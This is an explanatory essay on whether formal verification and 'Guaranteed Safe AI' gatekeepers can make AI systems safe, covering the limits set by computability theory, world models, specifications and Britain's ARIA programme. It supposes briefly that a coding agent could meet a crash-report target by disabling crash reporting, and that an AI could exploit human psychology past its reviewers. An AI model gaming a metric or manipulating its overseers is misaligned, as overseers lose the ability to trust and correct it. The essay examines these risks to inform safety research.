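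Suppose the memory is a row of digits, and the program reads one digit at a time. It is now reading a 1. The digits to its left, nearest first, are 2 and 1, which the loop stores as 0.21. The digits to its right are 1 and 2, stored as 0.12. If the program replaces the current digit with a 2 and moves one place to the right, the new state is

left = (2 + 0.21)/10 = 0.221

current digit = 1, the first digit of 0.12

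right = 10 × 0.12 − 1 = 0.2

Simple piecewise-linear rules can do this arithmetic, so the loop can run any program. An algorithm that could always decide whether the loop ever reaches the state that stands for "finished" would solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists.

The theorem rules out a universal tool for questions about behavior with no time limit, so faster computers alone could not close that gap. Proofs about particular control loops are still possible, and researchers have already found invariants and Lyapunov functions for some. For a fixed number of steps, Akintunde and colleagues give a method that always reaches the correct answer, though the computation it needs can grow exponentially. Their construction also needs numbers with unlimited decimal places. A 64-bit number holds about 16 digits, and random disturbances of a thousandth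 would corrupt all but the first few.

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, is more general. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Although an AI system is a program, the theorem doesn't rule out deciding whether a fixed network with bounded inputs is safe. The theorem depends on programs that might run forever, whereas such a network does a fixed number of calculations and stops. On a real computer the possible inputs are also finite in number, so running the network on each of them would settle any question about its outputs that a program can check. Nobody could actually do this for the more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, but the obstacle is the number of prompts, not Rice's theorem.

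Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must correctly judge any program an agent might write. A checker can avoid this limit by rejecting every program it can't judge, but it will then reject some safe ones. Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries are also consistent with the theorem, because Claude had to find a proof for each of 123 libraries, not a method that works for all programs.

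A result from April 2026 uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because there is no description much shorter than the list itself. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes an input, the system's output and the safety policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that a sound formal system can't prove any statement of the form

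P(x) and K(x) > n

once n is large enough. Suppose it could do so for n equal to a billion. A program could then search through all the system's proofs, stop at the first that names a string with complexity above a billion, and print that string. This program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string's complexity would be low after all.

Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above some level of complexity doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem rules out a proof that a case x both complies with the policy, written P(x), and exceeds that level of complexity. The obstacle is proving the complexity, which a safety case doesn't need to do. Suppose the policy is that a car's commanded speed must not exceed 30, and the input is a picture with a million unpredictable pixels. Then x is extremely complex, but proving P(x) takes a single comparison.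 For any policy that a program can check case by case, a fixed verifier can likewise certify every compliant case, however complex. Hasan also recommends attaching a proof to each output, and a program that checked those proofs would itself be a fixed verifier.

*On Controllability of AI* includes a different kind of objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This objection concerns the link between the proof and the world, so it would remain even if verification took no effort.

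### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan for strengthening that link is Guaranteed Safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it by three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

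Closed-loop verification already has a model of the world (the plant equations), a specification and a verifier. The plan is to extend all three to AI systems that give medical advice, manage data centres or design proteins. The AI can remain a black box. It proposes an action, and a "gatekeeper" lets the action through only if it passes the verifier's check. The gatekeeper works like a shield, but with a much larger model of the world.

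Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models go from level 0 (none) to level 5 (a specification that holds in every possible world), specifications from 0 to 7 (a formula for everything people might want) and verifiers from 0 to 10 (a proof that a person can read and check). On these scales, the quadrotor proof has a level 9 verifier but only a level 3 specification. Dalrymple and colleagues put world models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5. That seems generous, because engineers wrote the racing car's lidar model and it left out reflections.

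The paper presents all this as part of a portfolio that also includes testing. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further, arguing that provable safety is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI (AI whose general abilities match or exceed a person's). They hold that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems", and that people could then require even an inscrutable AI to prove that its recommended actions are safe. The past year's software proofs make this believable for digital systems, but the claim has much less support for social systems.

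### Finding a formula for harm

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the specification is hard to write. For example, whether a chatbot's advice does harm depends on who follows it and on their circumstances, so a specification that forbids harmful advice needs a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

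The usual remedy is to replace harm with something measurable. The company whose coding agent writes updates might require that no more than 1,000 customers' machines send a crash report on any day. Crash reports would normally track real crashes well. But an update that disabled crash reporting would also meet the requirement, and an agent that searched hard for ways to meet it might find that one. A measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law.

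AI systems could help here by suggesting specifications, criticising them and looking for cases where two candidates differ. If verification took no effort, an engineer could search for an update that satisfies the crash-report rule but still crashes a million machines, and see the flaw in the rule immediately. But the search requires an exact definition of a crash, and somebody has to decide which of the two rules was intended.

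The other remedy is to specify less. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. One version would keep a list of dangerous genomes and refuse any order that shares 50 consecutive letters with one of them. This rule is exact, and verifying that a program follows it looks quite feasible. The rule would not stop somebody who ordered 49-letter pieces and joined them, or who designed a virus unlike any on the list.

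A more ambitious example in the same paper is an AI that approves a DNA sequence only if the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. This example has drawn the sharpest criticism. Andrew Dickson, in an essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, objects that it would require predicting what a new virus does inside a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life, and a person has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, describes proposals of this kind as asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Progress may well be faster than that, but the difficulty is a lack of biological knowledge, which no verifier can supply.

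### Modelling a world with people in it

Dickson's general objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to exhaustively check part of its landing system. The proof didn't cover short circuits or the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would leave most of that risk in place.

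Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, counts the essay and the talk among the most substantive critiques and answers them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In another reply, Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that the approach promises a bound on the risk, not the zero failure rate Dickson had suggested. This correction is fair for Dalrymple and colleagues, though Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro quite well. A bound on risk still depends on the world model, whose probabilities must also be right.

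The original paper gives several answers to the worry that the world is too complicated to model. One is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions do help reviewers, but different kinds of evidence rely on different assumptions. Waymo's record on real roads, for example, doesn't depend on a model of the sensors.

A less convincing answer is that an AI capable of carrying out complicated plans reliably would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Planning only requires a model good enough to find one plan that works, while verification requires a model that covers every way the system could fail.

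A third is that AI can build the models. A language model could write them as programs for experts to check, or a learning system could produce many possible models and weigh them by how well they fit the data. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists verifiable world models as a goal, but describes them as still "challenging to construct". Keeping several models protects against picking the wrong one but makes the system less useful, as with the safety filter that had to allow for a range of growth factors. Keeping more models also doesn't help if they all leave out reflections.

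Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people nondeterministically. The model gives a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres from a car's path and might step in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 1.25 seconds to stop. The pedestrian could cover 3.75 metres in that time, so safety can't be guaranteed at that speed. At 5 metres per second, the car stops in 0.625 seconds and the pedestrian covers less than 1.9 metres, so safety can be proved. The proof doesn't require predicting the pedestrian's intentions, but the car has to roughly halve its speed.

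This works because bodies have a top speed. It is far from clear what the corresponding limit would be on what people can come to believe or agree to. If the model assumes that the two reviewers of the coding agent's work might approve anything, it allows every harmful update and can't be used to prove that any will be blocked. Any limit on how often the reviewers make mistakes has to come from trials. Ammann's reply presents Guaranteed Safe AI as suited to systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly, because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology", and nobody seems to have a good answer. A gatekeeper can avoid the problem by restricting what the AI sends to people, for example to designs that a program can check, but this rules out most conversation.

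### When the world changes after the proof

If verification took no time or compute, a developer could check each new version of a model before using it, but this wouldn't address changes in the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include this in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably satisfies its specification for n steps will do so in reality with probability at least

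(1 − ε)ⁿ

The coding agent's safety claim covers 90 days and allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If the agent acts once a minute, n is 129,600, and ε can be at most about 1 in 130 million. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 390 million steps without an error in the model. That is 740 years for one agent, or about nine months for a thousand agents running in parallel, provided their errors are independent. The formula overstates the risk, because many errors in a model do no harm. But a long guarantee about the real world still needs a great deal of evidence that the model is accurate, even if the proof itself takes no effort.

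The proposed remedy is to approve the system for a limited period, after which it must either pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. During that period, a monitor checks for signs that the world model is wrong. The guarantee holds only if that model is right, so monitoring is useful even with a proof. One critic who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That is too harsh, although the need for a monitor does show that the proof alone isn't enough.

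### ARIA's programme changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

In November 2025 the agency cancelled part of the plan, a competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the project. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

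A new plan followed in May 2026. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme will focus first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. HACMS, a US defence research programme, is a good precedent because its verified software withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a helicopter with people on board.

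Cybersecurity is also where the structural gaps are smallest, because a firewall, for example, receives packets in a known format and its rules can be exact. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and the state of politics, not to any failure to build world models. It still wants to reach energy networks and medical devices later, but its plan no longer depends on governments requiring a gatekeeper for every powerful AI.

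Ammann also expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as the search for proofs scales up. ARIA is funding tools to help people examine them, including some that show reviewers hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. AI agents will also help draft the specifications, and Ammann says it is an open question how far the programme can rely on those agents being aligned.
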